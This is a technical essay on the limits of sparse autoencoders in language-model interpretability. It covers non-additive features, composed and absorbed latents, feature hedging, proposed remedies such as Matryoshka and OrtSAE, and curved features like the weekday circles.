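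A large house activates the size direction, but no animal feature passes the threshold, so the sum over animals is zero. The two sets are therefore interchangeable only for inputs where animals account for all the activity in these 50 dimensions.

### What each dictionary does to a circuit diagram

No choice of dictionary makes all the circuits in Bushnaq's example look simple in a circuit diagram with latents as nodes. One of his imaginary circuits strengthens an association with rainbows in response to "space" together with "cat". The table compares this circuit's "cat" input with the input to a circuit that reads size.

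| Dictionary | Edges that carry the "cat" input | Edges that carry the size input |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 animals | One | Up to 1,000 |
| 50 attributes | Up to 50 | One |
| Both, with halved values | One for half of the input, up to 50 for the rest | One for half of the input, up to 1,000 for the rest |

The last row follows from the two-dimensional case. With the values halved, the circuit that reads "bear" receives 0.5 from the bear latent, $0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.18$ from size and $0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.32$ from furriness. These add up to the correct total of 1, but switching off the bear latent would remove only half of it.

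The diagram for a single sentence can hide this. Few animal features are active at once, so a dictionary of them shows only one or two edges into the size circuit. In another sentence, the edges come from other animal features. Someone who studied only sentences about elephants and whales could conclude that the circuit detects those animals, and would fail to predict how it responds to a large house.

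An SAE will tend to learn the animal dictionary because one active latent is sparser than 50. This would be true even if every circuit in the model read attributes.

Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's 2024 updates, considered additivity more important than the assumption that features are scalars. If additivity failed, he wrote, it would be "back to the drawing board", with basic questions such as how to think about weights reopened. Bushnaq's example is a milder failure. One could treat the 50 dimensions as a single 50-dimensional feature, which Olah's definition allows, and this feature could still add to everything else in the activation. But the description would no longer mention elephants or size, although the model has circuits for both.

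### Are the attributes the real units?

Some commenters on the example argued that an elephant fully determined by its attributes is only a combination of them, so a good dictionary should list the attributes, which can vary freely, and leave out "elephant". Bushnaq answers that one can call the attributes the base units, but some directions in the space they span still have their own circuits, which are very hard to recognise in terms of attributes. The commenters' reasoning would also make neurons the real units, since every feature in a layer of neurons is a mixture of them.

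The 50 attributes describe the activations exactly, so the commenters are right about features of the activations, but these attributes are not enough as features of the model.

The commenters also doubted that such a model could represent an elephant with unusual attributes. Bushnaq replies that it can, within limits. If the elephant's coefficient for size is 0.14, subtracting one unit of size from the elephant direction lowers the elephant reading from 1 to 0.86, so the circuits for elephant facts still respond. The model couldn't override many attributes at once, but Bushnaq says random directions have the same limit. In 50 dimensions, only around $\sqrt{50}$, or about seven, features can be active together. If tiny elephants had facts of their own, the model could also store them as a separate animal. A "cute rabbit" also comes out cuter in this model than either "cute" or "rabbit" alone,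 which Bushnaq doesn't find odd.

### Does an elephant need a label of its own?

A related objection is that, to have a real concept of an elephant, a model needs a direction that means "elephant" whatever attributes the animal has. One commenter imagined further training that teaches the model which animals' names score well in Scrabble, so that it adds a Scrabble attribute. An old circuit that stores the fact that elephants fear mice would still read the old mixture of attributes, while new circuits would read a mixture that includes the Scrabble score. The old and new circuits would then share no elephant direction. Bushnaq answers that further training could also slightly shift an ordinary elephant direction, and that in either case a good tool should report two similar but distinct features.

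He also argues that the example still works if animals do have labels. In this version, the animals occupy 100 dimensions, with 50 for attributes and 50 in which each animal has a random label. He expects the same problem with any dictionary.

This reply is weaker than the original example because each activation is now the animal's label plus its attributes, so a dictionary of 1,000 labels and 50 attributes adds up to it exactly. If the circuits for elephant facts read only the label, the circuit diagram is simple too. The problem returns only if they read the whole elephant direction, because part of their input then comes from the attributes. Reading the whole direction could help, since random directions overlap less in 100 dimensions than in 50, with a typical cosine of 0.10 instead of 0.14. But elephants and rhinos share many attributes, so the label alone may separate them better.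 Which direction a circuit reads is an empirical question, and the objection applies to circuits that read only the label.

### Could a dictionary mix the two sets?

Another commenter suggested choosing whichever units give the shortest description of each input. An ordinary rabbit would need only the "rabbit" latent, and an unusually cute one would need "rabbit" plus 0.2 of "cute". This rebuilds both activations with very few latents.

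The latent values still don't match the values that the circuits read. Suppose the rabbit direction includes 0.3 of cuteness. A circuit that reads cuteness gets 0.3 from an ordinary rabbit and 0.5 from a cute one, while the "cute" latent has the values 0 and 0.2. The circuit gets the missing 0.3 through the rabbit latent, and it gets the cuteness of other animals through their latents, so it again has edges from every animal with some cuteness. Bushnaq argues that even a perfect encoder can't solve this problem, because as long as the dictionary contains both sets of directions and has to add up to the activation, its latent values can't all equal the values that the circuits use.

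A shortest-description method could still work if it shortened the description of the computation instead of the activation. It could then list "rabbit" and "cute" as inputs to different circuits without requiring them to add up to the activation. Bushnaq proposes a method of this kind, which first breaks the weights into simple circuits and then infers the features from the directions those circuits read and write.

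### Reading a feature and changing it

Even when features do add up to the activation, the best direction for reading a feature can differ from the best one for changing it. Suppose an activation is the sum of two independent features with directions $(1,\ 0)$ and $(0.6,\ 0.8)$. A vector that reads the first feature without interference must be perpendicular to the second feature's direction, which gives $(1,\ -0.75)$. But adding $(1,\ 0)$ is what raises the first feature by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. Adding enough of the readout vector to raise the first feature by 1 would also lower the second by 0.6.

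A probe trained on data finds the readout vector because it learns to cancel whatever else varies. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured the consequences in three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They started from the mean difference $\Delta\mu$, the average activation for texts with a concept minus the average for texts without it, and constructed a family of directions

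$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1} \Delta\mu$$

where $\Sigma_W$ describes how activations vary among texts of the same class. A very large $\lambda$ gives the mean difference itself. A smaller one tilts the direction away from variation that has nothing to do with the concept. For steering, they added each direction to the activation and compared the effects at an equal disturbance of the model's predictions on neutral text.

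The best probes scored a random text with the concept above a random text without it 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% for the mean difference. But the best steering directions were at least as close to the mean difference as the best probes were in 59 of 60 cases, across ten layers, three models and two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment. For truthfulness, the best probe direction shifted the model's preference for true answers 21–64% as much as the mean difference did. For sentiment, the best probe direction and the mean difference steered about equally well. A direction between them steered 27–56% better than the mean difference, though this advantage shrank or vanished when the probing and steering texts matched.

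These results are a reason to test a probe before reusing it for steering. Ordinary additive features would produce the same gap, so the results are not evidence for Bushnaq's example. His example adds the possibility that no clean intervention exists. In the two-dimensional case, raising size by one unit while holding the furriness reading fixed raises the bear reading by 0.6, so no vector can raise size without changing at least one of the other two readings.

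### What would show that real models are like this

Bushnaq's example shows that features can be read out linearly without adding up to the activation. He guesses that this is common, because a language model consists of many circuits and he sees little reason for them all to use the same set of directions. Existing evidence from real models only partly supports this guess.

*Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) shows that words and attributes share a structured space in two Llama models. Kozlowski and Boutyline computed vectors for 360 words and for 32 scales, such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly. The words' projections onto the scales correlated with human ratings, from just above 0.3 for the weakest scale to above 0.8 for the strongest. The scales also overlapped heavily. Three dimensions captured more than 45% of the variance among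 the scale vectors in the smaller model and more than 33% in the larger one, compared with about 9% if the scales were perpendicular. When Kozlowski and Boutyline pushed a word along one scale, the model's ratings of it on other scales also changed, roughly in proportion to the cosine between the scales.

The overlaps therefore affect what the model does, as they would in Bushnaq's example. But the experiment doesn't identify the circuits involved. The model might read only the attributes and have no circuit that responds to a particular word's direction as a whole.

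Structured geometry can also arise without any circuits that use it. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, studied word2vec, a method that derives word vectors from how often words appear near each other. They observed that words closer in a taxonomy co-occur more often, and predicted that the main directions of variation in the vectors would first separate animals from plants, then birds from fish and flowers from trees. They found this pattern in word2vec, which has no later layers that could use it, and in the vectors that a Gemma model uses to score next tokens. Finding that a model arranges animals by their attributes therefore does not by itself show that it computes with both the animals and their attributes.

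A direct test would first find a circuit that responds to a particular animal, such as an elephant, and other circuits that respond to attributes. It would then check whether the direction the animal circuit reads lies mostly in the space spanned by the directions the attribute circuits read. Chance overlap would be easy to rule out, because in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, a random direction has only about 2% of its squared length in a given 50-dimensional subspace. One could then add an elephant's attribute vectors to the activations on a text that mentions no elephant, and check whether the circuits for elephant facts respond. If they respond only to a separate elephant label, an ordinary dictionary of labels and attributes would be enough for this part of the model.

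Tools for the first step exist on a small scale. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the weights of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes each piece by the quantities the test needs: the direction it reads, the direction it writes and the tokens on which it matters. Attributes may be a hard case, though, because the model could use a general one, such as size, on almost every token. In the online discussion of the Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues paper, one commenter concedes that the method would have trouble separating many circuits in the same layer if the model used all of them on every token.

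## How the sparsity penalty combines separate features

An SAE can miss a model's features even when they add up to the model's activations, a case Bushnaq's objection doesn't cover. The SAE's loss penalizes active latents, and merging two features into one latent can reduce how many are active.

### Blue squares and red circles

Suppose a model represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles. It has one feature for each colour and each shape, with perpendicular directions of length one, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. The activation for a blue square is then $a_{\text{blue}} + a_{\text{square}}$. An SAE with four latents can reconstruct all four activations perfectly with either of two dictionaries:

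| Dictionary | Latent values for a blue square | Active latents (L0) | Sum of values (L1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue, red, square, circle | blue = 1, square = 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Blue square, red square, blue circle, red circle | blue square = √2 | 1 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

"Blue square" is a composed latent, meaning it stands for a combination of features. Decoder directions have length one, so its direction is $(a_{\text{blue}} + a_{\text{square}})/\sqrt{2}$, and the latent must take the value $\sqrt{2}$ to rebuild the activation. A one-pass encoder can compute this value exactly. It projects the activation onto the blue-square direction, doubles the result and subtracts $\sqrt{2}$, which gives $\sqrt{2}$ for a blue square and zero or less for the other three objects. Both dictionaries have zero reconstruction error, so the penalty separates them only by sparsity, and the composed one is sparser on either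 measure.

This holds even if colour and shape vary independently. Each of the four objects then makes up a quarter of the data, and each incurs a smaller penalty with the composed dictionary. The penalty depends on how many latents an input requires, and every object has both a colour and a shape, however the two are correlated.

A larger dictionary leaves more room for latents that combine features. Ten colours and ten shapes need 20 latents if each colour and shape has its own, but 100 if each colour-shape pair does.

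### Toy experiments and the choice of basis

Demian Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, argued that composition can also leave rare features without a latent. In his example, a model has three features and an SAE has three latents. Features 1 and 2 are common and often occur together, while feature 3 is rare. The SAE might use its latents for feature 1 alone, feature 2 alone and the two together, leaving none for feature 3. With features of strength one and $\lambda = 0.1$, the combined latent lowers the loss by about 0.06 whenever features 1 and 2 occur together, and the lack of a latent for feature 3 raises it by about 0.9 whenever feature 3 occurs. Leaving feature 3 out therefore lowers the total loss if features 1 and 2 occur together more than about 15 times as often as feature 3.

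A fourth latent could represent feature 3, but the SAE might instead use it for another mixture of features 1 and 2, with different relative strengths. Till suspected that composition also explains why Bricken and colleagues found separate latents for "the" in mathematical prose and "the" in physics writing.

Three weeks later, Evan Anders and colleagues published a test of the basic idea. They trained a toy model, like that of Elhage and colleagues, to store four features in two dimensions. The features formed two pairs, like two colours and two shapes, and every input contained one feature from each pair. The toy model stored the members of each pair in opposite directions, with the two pairs at right angles. Anders and colleagues then trained SAEs on the model's activations. The SAEs mostly learned the diagonals between these directions, which correspond to combinations such as "blue square".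 This happened when the two features in an input always had equal strengths and, even more cleanly, when their strengths varied independently.

Commenters objected that the result was not a failure of the SAEs. A plane has infinitely many pairs of perpendicular axes, and the activations don't show which pair the experimenters started from. When the strengths are equal, every activation lies exactly on a diagonal, so the diagonals describe the data better. Anders accepted this criticism.

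When the strengths are independent, the activations fill a square instead of clustering on the diagonals, but the L1 penalty is still lower for latents that follow the diagonals. For strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, the values of these latents add up to about 0.94 on average, compared with 1 for latents that follow the compass points. The experiment thus shows which directions give a lower penalty, but it can't show that the compass points are the model's real features, because a model that used the diagonals could have produced the same activations.

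Anders and colleagues also tried data in which 75% of inputs contained only one feature. On this data, the average penalty is lower for the compass points (0.63) than for the diagonals (0.77). More SAEs learned the individual features, but some still didn't, so training doesn't always reach the solution with the lowest loss. Till suggested that such tiny SAEs may get stuck more easily than large ones.

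### When separate latents are sparser

Composing features no longer reduces the number of active latents when each input contains several features from each group. Suppose an activation contains $k$ colours and $k$ shapes, and a composed latent is active whenever its colour and its shape are both present. Composition then needs $k^2$ active latents, while separation needs $2k$. With three colours and three shapes, composition needs nine and separation needs six, so limiting the number of active latents favours keeping the features separate.

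This counterexample is weaker for the L1 penalty. Each of the $k^2$ composed latents needs a value of $\sqrt{2}/k$, for a total of $\sqrt{2}\,k$, which is still less than $2k$. An ideal sparse code could match each colour with one shape and use only $k$ composed latents. But every such matching fits the activation equally well, and a one-pass encoder has no simple way to select one.

The sparser dictionary may not contain the features the model uses. If objects appear one at a time, a sparse autoencoder will learn latents for combinations such as "blue square", even if the model reads colour and shape separately. Another model might have a single circuit for blue squares, for instance because some fact is true only of them, even if separate colours and shapes would describe its activations more sparsely. Two models with identical activations at one layer would yield the same dictionary even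 if their later layers read different features, so sparsity alone can't show which features a model uses.

Composed latents are still informative. If later layers use only "red", a researcher can add the effects of "red square" and "red circle" to get the effect of "red". This is easy with two shapes, but with hundreds of combinations the researcher must first work out which latents belong together.

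### Feature absorption

A similar error occurs when one feature implies another. For example, if a model has one feature for the word "short" and another for "starts with S", the "starts with S" feature (the parent) is active whenever the "short" feature (the child) is. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) show in *A is for Absorption* that an SAE can lower its loss by moving part of the parent feature into the child's latent.

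Let $a_1$ be the parent's direction and $a_2$ the child's, perpendicular and of length one. If each feature has its own latent, both latents have the value 1 on "short" and the penalty is proportional to 2. Now let the child's decoder write $a_2 + \delta a_1$, so that it supplies a share $\delta$ of the parent's direction. To avoid counting this share twice, the parent's encoder reads along $a_1 - \delta a_2$, which gives $1 - \delta$ on "short". The reconstruction is still exact:

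$$(1 - \delta)\,a_1 + (a_2 + \delta a_1) = a_1 + a_2$$

The latent values now add up to $2 - \delta$, and nothing changes for other words that start with S. Every increase in $\delta$ lowers the penalty until, at $\delta = 1$, the parent's latent is silent on "short". (The proof lets the child's decoder direction grow longer than one. If its length is fixed at one, the sum falls from 2 to $\sqrt{2}$ instead of 1, so the incentive remains.)

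Chanin and colleagues found this pattern in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. In one SAE, latent 6510 responds to most tokens that start with S but not to "short", where latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", is active instead. Latent 1085's decoder direction is only about a fifth as well aligned with a linear probe's "starts with S" direction as latent 6510's is. But latent 1085 is about five times as active as latent 6510 usually is, so it contributes a similar amount along the probe's direction.

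The researchers then prompted the model for the first letter of "short". Switching off latent 1085 reduced the model's preference for "S" far more than switching off any other latent, but had almost no effect once they had removed the probe direction from it. The model therefore uses the "starts with S" direction on this token, even though the latent that seems to represent that direction does not activate.

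Absorption occurred in all of the hundreds of SAEs tested, and it increased with dictionary size and with sparsity. It can occur even if the child sometimes appears without its parent. In a toy experiment where this happened 5% of the time, the parent's latent fell from 1 to 0.67 when both were present. The original measure counts only cases in which none of the parent's latents activate and a single other latent clearly takes their place, so it misses this partial absorption. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, therefore uses a version that also counts partial absorption and absorption by several latents.

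These measurements concern the spelling of single tokens, which is convenient to test because the right answer is always known. SAEs may capture other hierarchies better. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* reports evidence that SAEs trained on two text-embedding models recovered features at every level of a hierarchy.

A strong penalty can also have the reverse effect, in which a parent's latent replaces those of its children. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, call this absorption too, and calculate when it pays. Suppose $k$ children are active, such as "apple", "banana" and "pear", and each consists of a shared "fruit" direction plus a part of its own with length $\alpha$. If training charges $\lambda$ per active latent, the children's latents cost $k\lambda$. A single "fruit" latent costs $\lambda$ plus an error of $k\alpha^2$, since it misses every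 child's own part. The "fruit" latent is cheaper when

$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}$$

With three fruits and $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.375.

### Feature hedging

Absorption requires one latent for the parent feature and another for the child. If the dictionary has room for only one of them, the SAE may blend the two features. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) demonstrated this with an SAE that had a single latent. Feature 1 was present in 25% of inputs, and feature 2 appeared only alongside it, in a fifth of those cases. The latent learned feature 1 plus about a quarter as much of feature 2, when ideally it would have represented only feature 1.

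The latent tilts towards feature 2 because this lowers the average reconstruction loss. A latent that points exactly along feature 1 has no error when feature 1 is alone and a squared error of 1 when both features are present, for an average of 0.05. A tilt of 0.24 towards feature 2 raises the error to 0.05 when feature 1 is alone and lowers it to 0.55 when both are present. Feature 1 appears alone four times as often as it appears with feature 2, but the average still falls to 0.038, the lowest a single latent can reach. This tilt is in line with the experiment. A stronger L1 penalty doesn't prevent the tilt, because feature 2 never appears alone and so the tilt doesn't make the latent active more often.

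Hedging requires only a correlation between the features. When the two features tended not to occur together, the latent included a negative amount of feature 2. When they tended to occur together but could also occur apart, a strong penalty could prevent hedging. When the features were only correlated, an SAE with two latents learned both correctly.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sparsity penalty | Reconstruction loss |
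| Relation between features | One implies the other | Any correlation |
| Latents | One for each feature | Too few for all features |
| Effect of a larger dictionary | Worse | Better |

To measure hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If an old latent had blended in a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's decoder direction should shift along the new latent's direction. They subtracted the shift expected by chance and trained an unextended copy on the same text for comparison. On Gemma 2 2B, hedging was far worse in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but it persisted at 65,536. In one case, a new latent for web page style sheets had its largest effect on an old latent for "rel", an HTML attribute used to link to style sheets and other files.

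Shrinking a dictionary to reduce absorption increases hedging. Since nobody knows how many features a language model has, there is no obvious dictionary size that avoids both errors.

### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train several nested dictionaries at once. In their main experiment, the first 2,048 latents had to reconstruct the activation alone, then the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. The loss adds up the errors of all five reconstructions. If a "starts with S" latent in the smallest dictionary doesn't activate on "short", the loss rises, because that dictionary's reconstruction can't use a "short" latent from further down the list.

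On Gemma 2 2B with 40 active latents per token, this reduced the absorption rate to 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE needed an average of one latent per first letter, rather than the BatchTopK SAE's three. Its decoder directions also overlapped less, which suggests less composition. However, its reconstruction was slightly worse, explaining 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and it took about 50% longer to train.

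Bussmann and colleagues conclude that these errors come from short-sighted training objectives and are not fundamental limits of SAEs. This looks too optimistic given the work on hedging, because the inner dictionaries are narrow SAEs and therefore hedge more. Hedging adds some of the child's direction to the parent's encoder and absorption subtracts some, so Chanin and colleagues tried to make the two cancel by giving the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss. In a toy model with one parent and three children, an inner weight of 0.25 gave nearly perfect latents. On Gemma 2 2B, reducing the weight by a quarter at each step inward beat both standard and ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several tests. But the right balance differs between features, and both errors remained.

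### Penalising overlap between directions

Till had proposed a different remedy, which was to penalise decoder directions that overlap. In the colour and shape example, "blue square" and "red square" share a shape and have a cosine of 0.5, whereas the four separate directions have cosines of zero, so the penalty favours separate latents. It did not help Anders and colleagues because, in their toy model, four diagonals in a plane are spaced exactly like four compass points, and the penalty can't distinguish the two arrangements.

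The idea worked better on a language model. *OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) penalises the squared cosine similarity between each latent and its closest neighbour. To keep the extra computation small, it splits the dictionary into random blocks at each training step and compares latents only within a block. On Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and 70 active per token, the method reduced absorption by 65% and composition by 15% compared with traditional SAEs. Explained variance was slightly lower than for BatchTopK and about two percentage points higher than for Matryoshka SAEs.

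Korznikov and colleagues measured composition by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. This method can split a latent such as "Einstein" into parts such as "German" and "physicist". Other studies measure composition by the cosine between each latent and its nearest neighbour. *C²R* (2026) adds a consistency term to the loss, and did slightly better on this second measure than OrtSAE and clearly better than BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. It also had the lowest absorption, including on a model with 8 billion parameters.

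Low cosines between an SAE's directions are weak evidence that it has found the model's features, because even in OrtSAE's dictionary the nearest neighbours are no further apart than in an untrained dictionary. OrtSAE's penalty is also based on the assumption that the model's features are nearly perpendicular. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) makes the same assumption and penalises all pairs of directions. If a model stores related features in overlapping directions, as Kozlowski and Boutyline found for attributes in two Llama models, the penalty pushes the dictionary away from those directions. The reduction in absorption is better evidence, because it was measured on a feature the researchers could identify independently.

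### Mixing and duplication in the most active latents

Average scores can hide errors in the latents that matter most to an explanation. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (October 2026) argue that a dictionary should consist of "atomic interpretable units". Each latent should stand for one concept, and each concept should have one latent. The dictionary should also cover all concepts, contain no unused latents and use only a few latents per input. They tested this on more than 600 SAEs of seven types and sampled over 28,000 latents.

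They ranked latents by dominance, a latent's average share of the total latent activity on an input. In the median SAE, the ten most frequently active latents accounted for 7.8% of this activity, although the dictionaries had 4,000 to 128,000 latents. Sparser SAEs tended to be more concentrated, so a stronger sparsity constraint may partly silence minor latents instead of separating features more finely.

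One test of whether latents stand for a single concept used two language models. The first wrote an explanation of each latent, and the second used that explanation to rank three texts by how strongly they activated the latent. Guessing would give the right order 17% of the time. The most dominant quarter of latents scored 61.8% on average, and the rest scored 64.1%.

The difference is small and varies by type of SAE. The most dominant quarter of latents scored lower in 65% of SAEs. In BatchTopK SAEs, accuracy was 61.5% for the most dominant quarter and 69.9% for the least dominant. Matryoshka SAEs also had a clear gap of 4 points. JumpReLU SAEs and an older type, Gated SAEs, had no significant gap, possibly because their settings left many latents active. The overall pattern persisted when the researchers compared latents that were active about equally often. It also appeared in 210 SAEs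 trained on synthetic data, where the concepts were known and no language model had to judge them.

Dominant latents also had more near-duplicates, which Zhang and Wang define as latents whose decoder vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.7. In the median SAE, a latent in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active latent. Dominance measures only activity within the SAE, so a dominant latent could have little effect on the model's output, although Zhang and Wang describe dominant latents as the ones that contribute most to the model's computation.

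Some near-duplicates write almost the same direction but respond in different contexts, which the study calls feature sharding. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one latent responds to "the" and another to possessives such as "whose". Their decoder directions have a cosine of 0.74, but their encoder directions only 0.21. In the sample, the first was active 316 times and the second 57 times, but they were active together only seven times. Adding either decoder direction to activations where both latents were off raised the model's score for the token "aim" by a similar amount, 0.56 and 0.61 on average. Sharding differs from composition, in which a single latent such as "blue square" writes both of its features.

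Among near-duplicate pairs in the wider sample, 21.5% were active in mostly different places, as sharding predicts. In another 15.3%, one latent was active almost only where the other was also active. Someone who examined only the first of the two Pythia latents would find its effect after "the" but miss the second latent's nearly identical effect after "whose".

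## What happens when a feature is curved or has several dimensions

Composition and absorption occur even when every feature is a single number with its own direction, but some features don't fit that description. The best-known examples are the days of the week and the months of the year, which several language models arrange in a circle, in calendar order. Researchers call a feature whose values trace a curve or surface in activation space a feature manifold. An SAE can reconstruct a feature manifold accurately and still split it across many latents, none of which shows its shape.

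### How the weekday circles came to light

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found the circles with SAEs. They reasoned that an SAE will use many latents to represent a feature that needs several dimensions, and that these latents will point in similar directions. So they took SAEs for GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B and grouped the latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. They then rebuilt the activations from each group's latents alone and plotted the result along its principal components, the directions in which the points vary most.

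In GPT-2, the weekdays, the months and the years of the 20th century each formed a circle. In Mistral 7B, the weekdays and months also formed circles. The circle usually appeared in the second and third components. The first component measured intensity, and the circle's radius grew with it, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

A two-dimensional plot alone is weak evidence of a two-dimensional feature, because two unrelated one-dimensional features also fill a plane. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. For example, the latitude and longitude of place names might be independent, while dog breeds with one direction each would never be active together. A circle doesn't split in either way. Its horizontal coordinate narrows the vertical one to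 two values, so the two are not independent, and both are active at almost every point.

Real data never meet such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues scored 1,000 groups of GPT-2 latents by how closely each group met them. The weekdays ranked 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. Several groups that nobody had picked out by eye scored higher, but the search produced few other clear shapes. The researchers could not tell whether such features are rare, whether most have more than two dimensions, or whether their method missed them.

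### Moving a weekday around the circle

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions. Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143 correctly. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10 correctly, although it has both circles, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

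The researchers then fitted a linear map from the activation on the weekday's token to a position on the circle. They moved the activation to another day's position and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day, so two numbers were nearly enough to represent the weekday. When they tried positions inside and outside the circle, where no real weekday lies, Mistral's answers depended mainly on the angle around the circle.

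At layer 8 of Mistral, where both planes came from, the plane found using SAE latents worked almost as well as the fitted one. It moved the model's preference between the old and new answers to −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the fitted plane. Two layers earlier, the fitted plane had almost no effect (0.03), while the SAE plane still reached −2.32. Looking at a group of latents together had therefore revealed something the model uses, even though no single latent represents it. Engels and colleagues question whether individual latents are the right units for explaining such a computation.

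### What a list of latents leaves out

Jake Mendel, writing at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, drew the stronger conclusion from the circles that superposition alone can't explain how features are arranged. Suppose someone has a perfect list of latents, knows exactly when each is active, and knows that their directions are nearly perpendicular but otherwise arbitrary. If superposition were a full explanation, they could use this information to build a substitute activation space that works as well as the original. For weekdays, the substitute would have the right latents active on the right words but would arrange their directions randomly, so a circuit that adds two days by turning through an angle would fail. Mendel thinks the order of the days needs explaining because it is much more surprising than if their directions were merely similar or shared a plane.

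Mendel argues that adding the decoder matrix to the list would reproduce the arrangement, since the matrix contains every direction, but wouldn't explain it any more than a copy of the model's weights would. Similarly, a table of the cosines between all pairs of latents determines the arrangement, apart from an overall rotation, but doesn't explain why Tuesday is between Monday and Wednesday.

He also suggests how SAEs could work well even if latents were not the units of the model's computation. In a space where the distance between two sentences equals their difference in meaning, a sentence about blue boats would lie near sentences about other blue things and near sentences about other boats. An SAE might find latents for "blue" and "boat" and score well, but these clusters would exist only because of how the space measures meaning.

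The argument is strongest where an experiment has shown that the arrangement matters, as one has for weekdays. In other cases, the order may be a by-product of the training text, like the taxonomies that Nava and Wyart found in word2vec.

### Three ways to cover a curve with straight directions

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways an SAE can represent a feature manifold. A summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the paper, compares latents to the blind men who each touch one part of an elephant (*Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*).

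In compact capture, one small set of latents $S$ reconstructs the whole manifold, so that

$$\Big\lVert x - \sum_{i \in S} f_i(x)\, d_i \Big\rVert \le \varepsilon$$

for every point $x$ on it. The set may contain no more latents than the manifold's subspace has dimensions. At a given intensity, the weekday circle lies off to one side of the origin, so three latents spaced around the cone could build every day. All three would be active on every weekday, and their relative values would identify the day.

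In shattering, each latent covers its own stretch of the manifold and almost never overlaps with the others. For the circle of days of the week, this would mean one latent per day. Dilution is an intermediate case in which many latents overlap and no small set of them accounts for the whole manifold. Some latents might respond to single days, and others to the weekend or the start of the week.

Bhalla and colleagues first trained TopK SAEs on synthetic activations made from 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. Compact capture peaked at about four active latents per input. The SAEs shattered the manifolds with fewer active latents and diluted them with more.

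The researchers then studied layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using nine kinds of concept, such as temperature, age, colour and weekday. They trained SAEs of five types and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each concept, they added latents one at a time, always choosing the one that most improved the reconstruction. On average, the reconstruction kept improving well after there were more latents than dimensions in the manifold, which is dilution. Some of the extra latents may describe other differences between the prompts. For example, the weekday prompts also varied the time of day. But individual latents also overlap in what they respond to. For the concept of years, most SAEs had latents that respond to one final digit, and so become active every ten years, alongside latents for the decade. For temperature, Goodfire shows one latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects"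 at one end of the curve and another for extreme heat at the other.

Bhalla and colleagues also moved activations step by step from one part of a manifold to the next. On a prompt about the temperature outside, the model's next word shifted smoothly through words such as "freezing", "chilly" and "hot", so these regions of activation space affect the output. The smoothness is weaker evidence that the curve itself is the unit of computation, because gradually replacing one ordinary feature with another could also shift the output smoothly.

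### Why training spends so many latents on one feature

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) proves that two factors can lead an SAE to use many latents where a few would span the same space.

The first is a shortage of active latents. Suppose a feature occupies $d$ dimensions, its activations have length $t$, and at most $k$ latents may be active for it at once. If $k$ is smaller than $d$, reconstructing every value to within an error $\varepsilon$ takes at least

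$$N \ge C \left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

decoder directions, where $C$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$. For a circle and one active latent, the exponent is 1, so the number of latents grows in proportion to the accuracy. On a circle of radius 1, evenly spaced latents need to number 32 for a maximum error of 0.1 and 315 for an error of 0.01. If two latents may be active at once, four latents at the compass points reconstruct the whole circle exactly. In three dimensions, a tenfold gain in accuracy raises the bound a hundredfold with one active latent, but only about threefold with two.

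The bound assumes that the feature's values fill a patch of the sphere in its subspace. It therefore doesn't apply to seven isolated points for the weekdays, which seven latents can reconstruct exactly, or to a thin curve that winds through ten dimensions. The budget $k$ counts only the active latents used for this feature, so it can't be determined from an SAE's overall L0.

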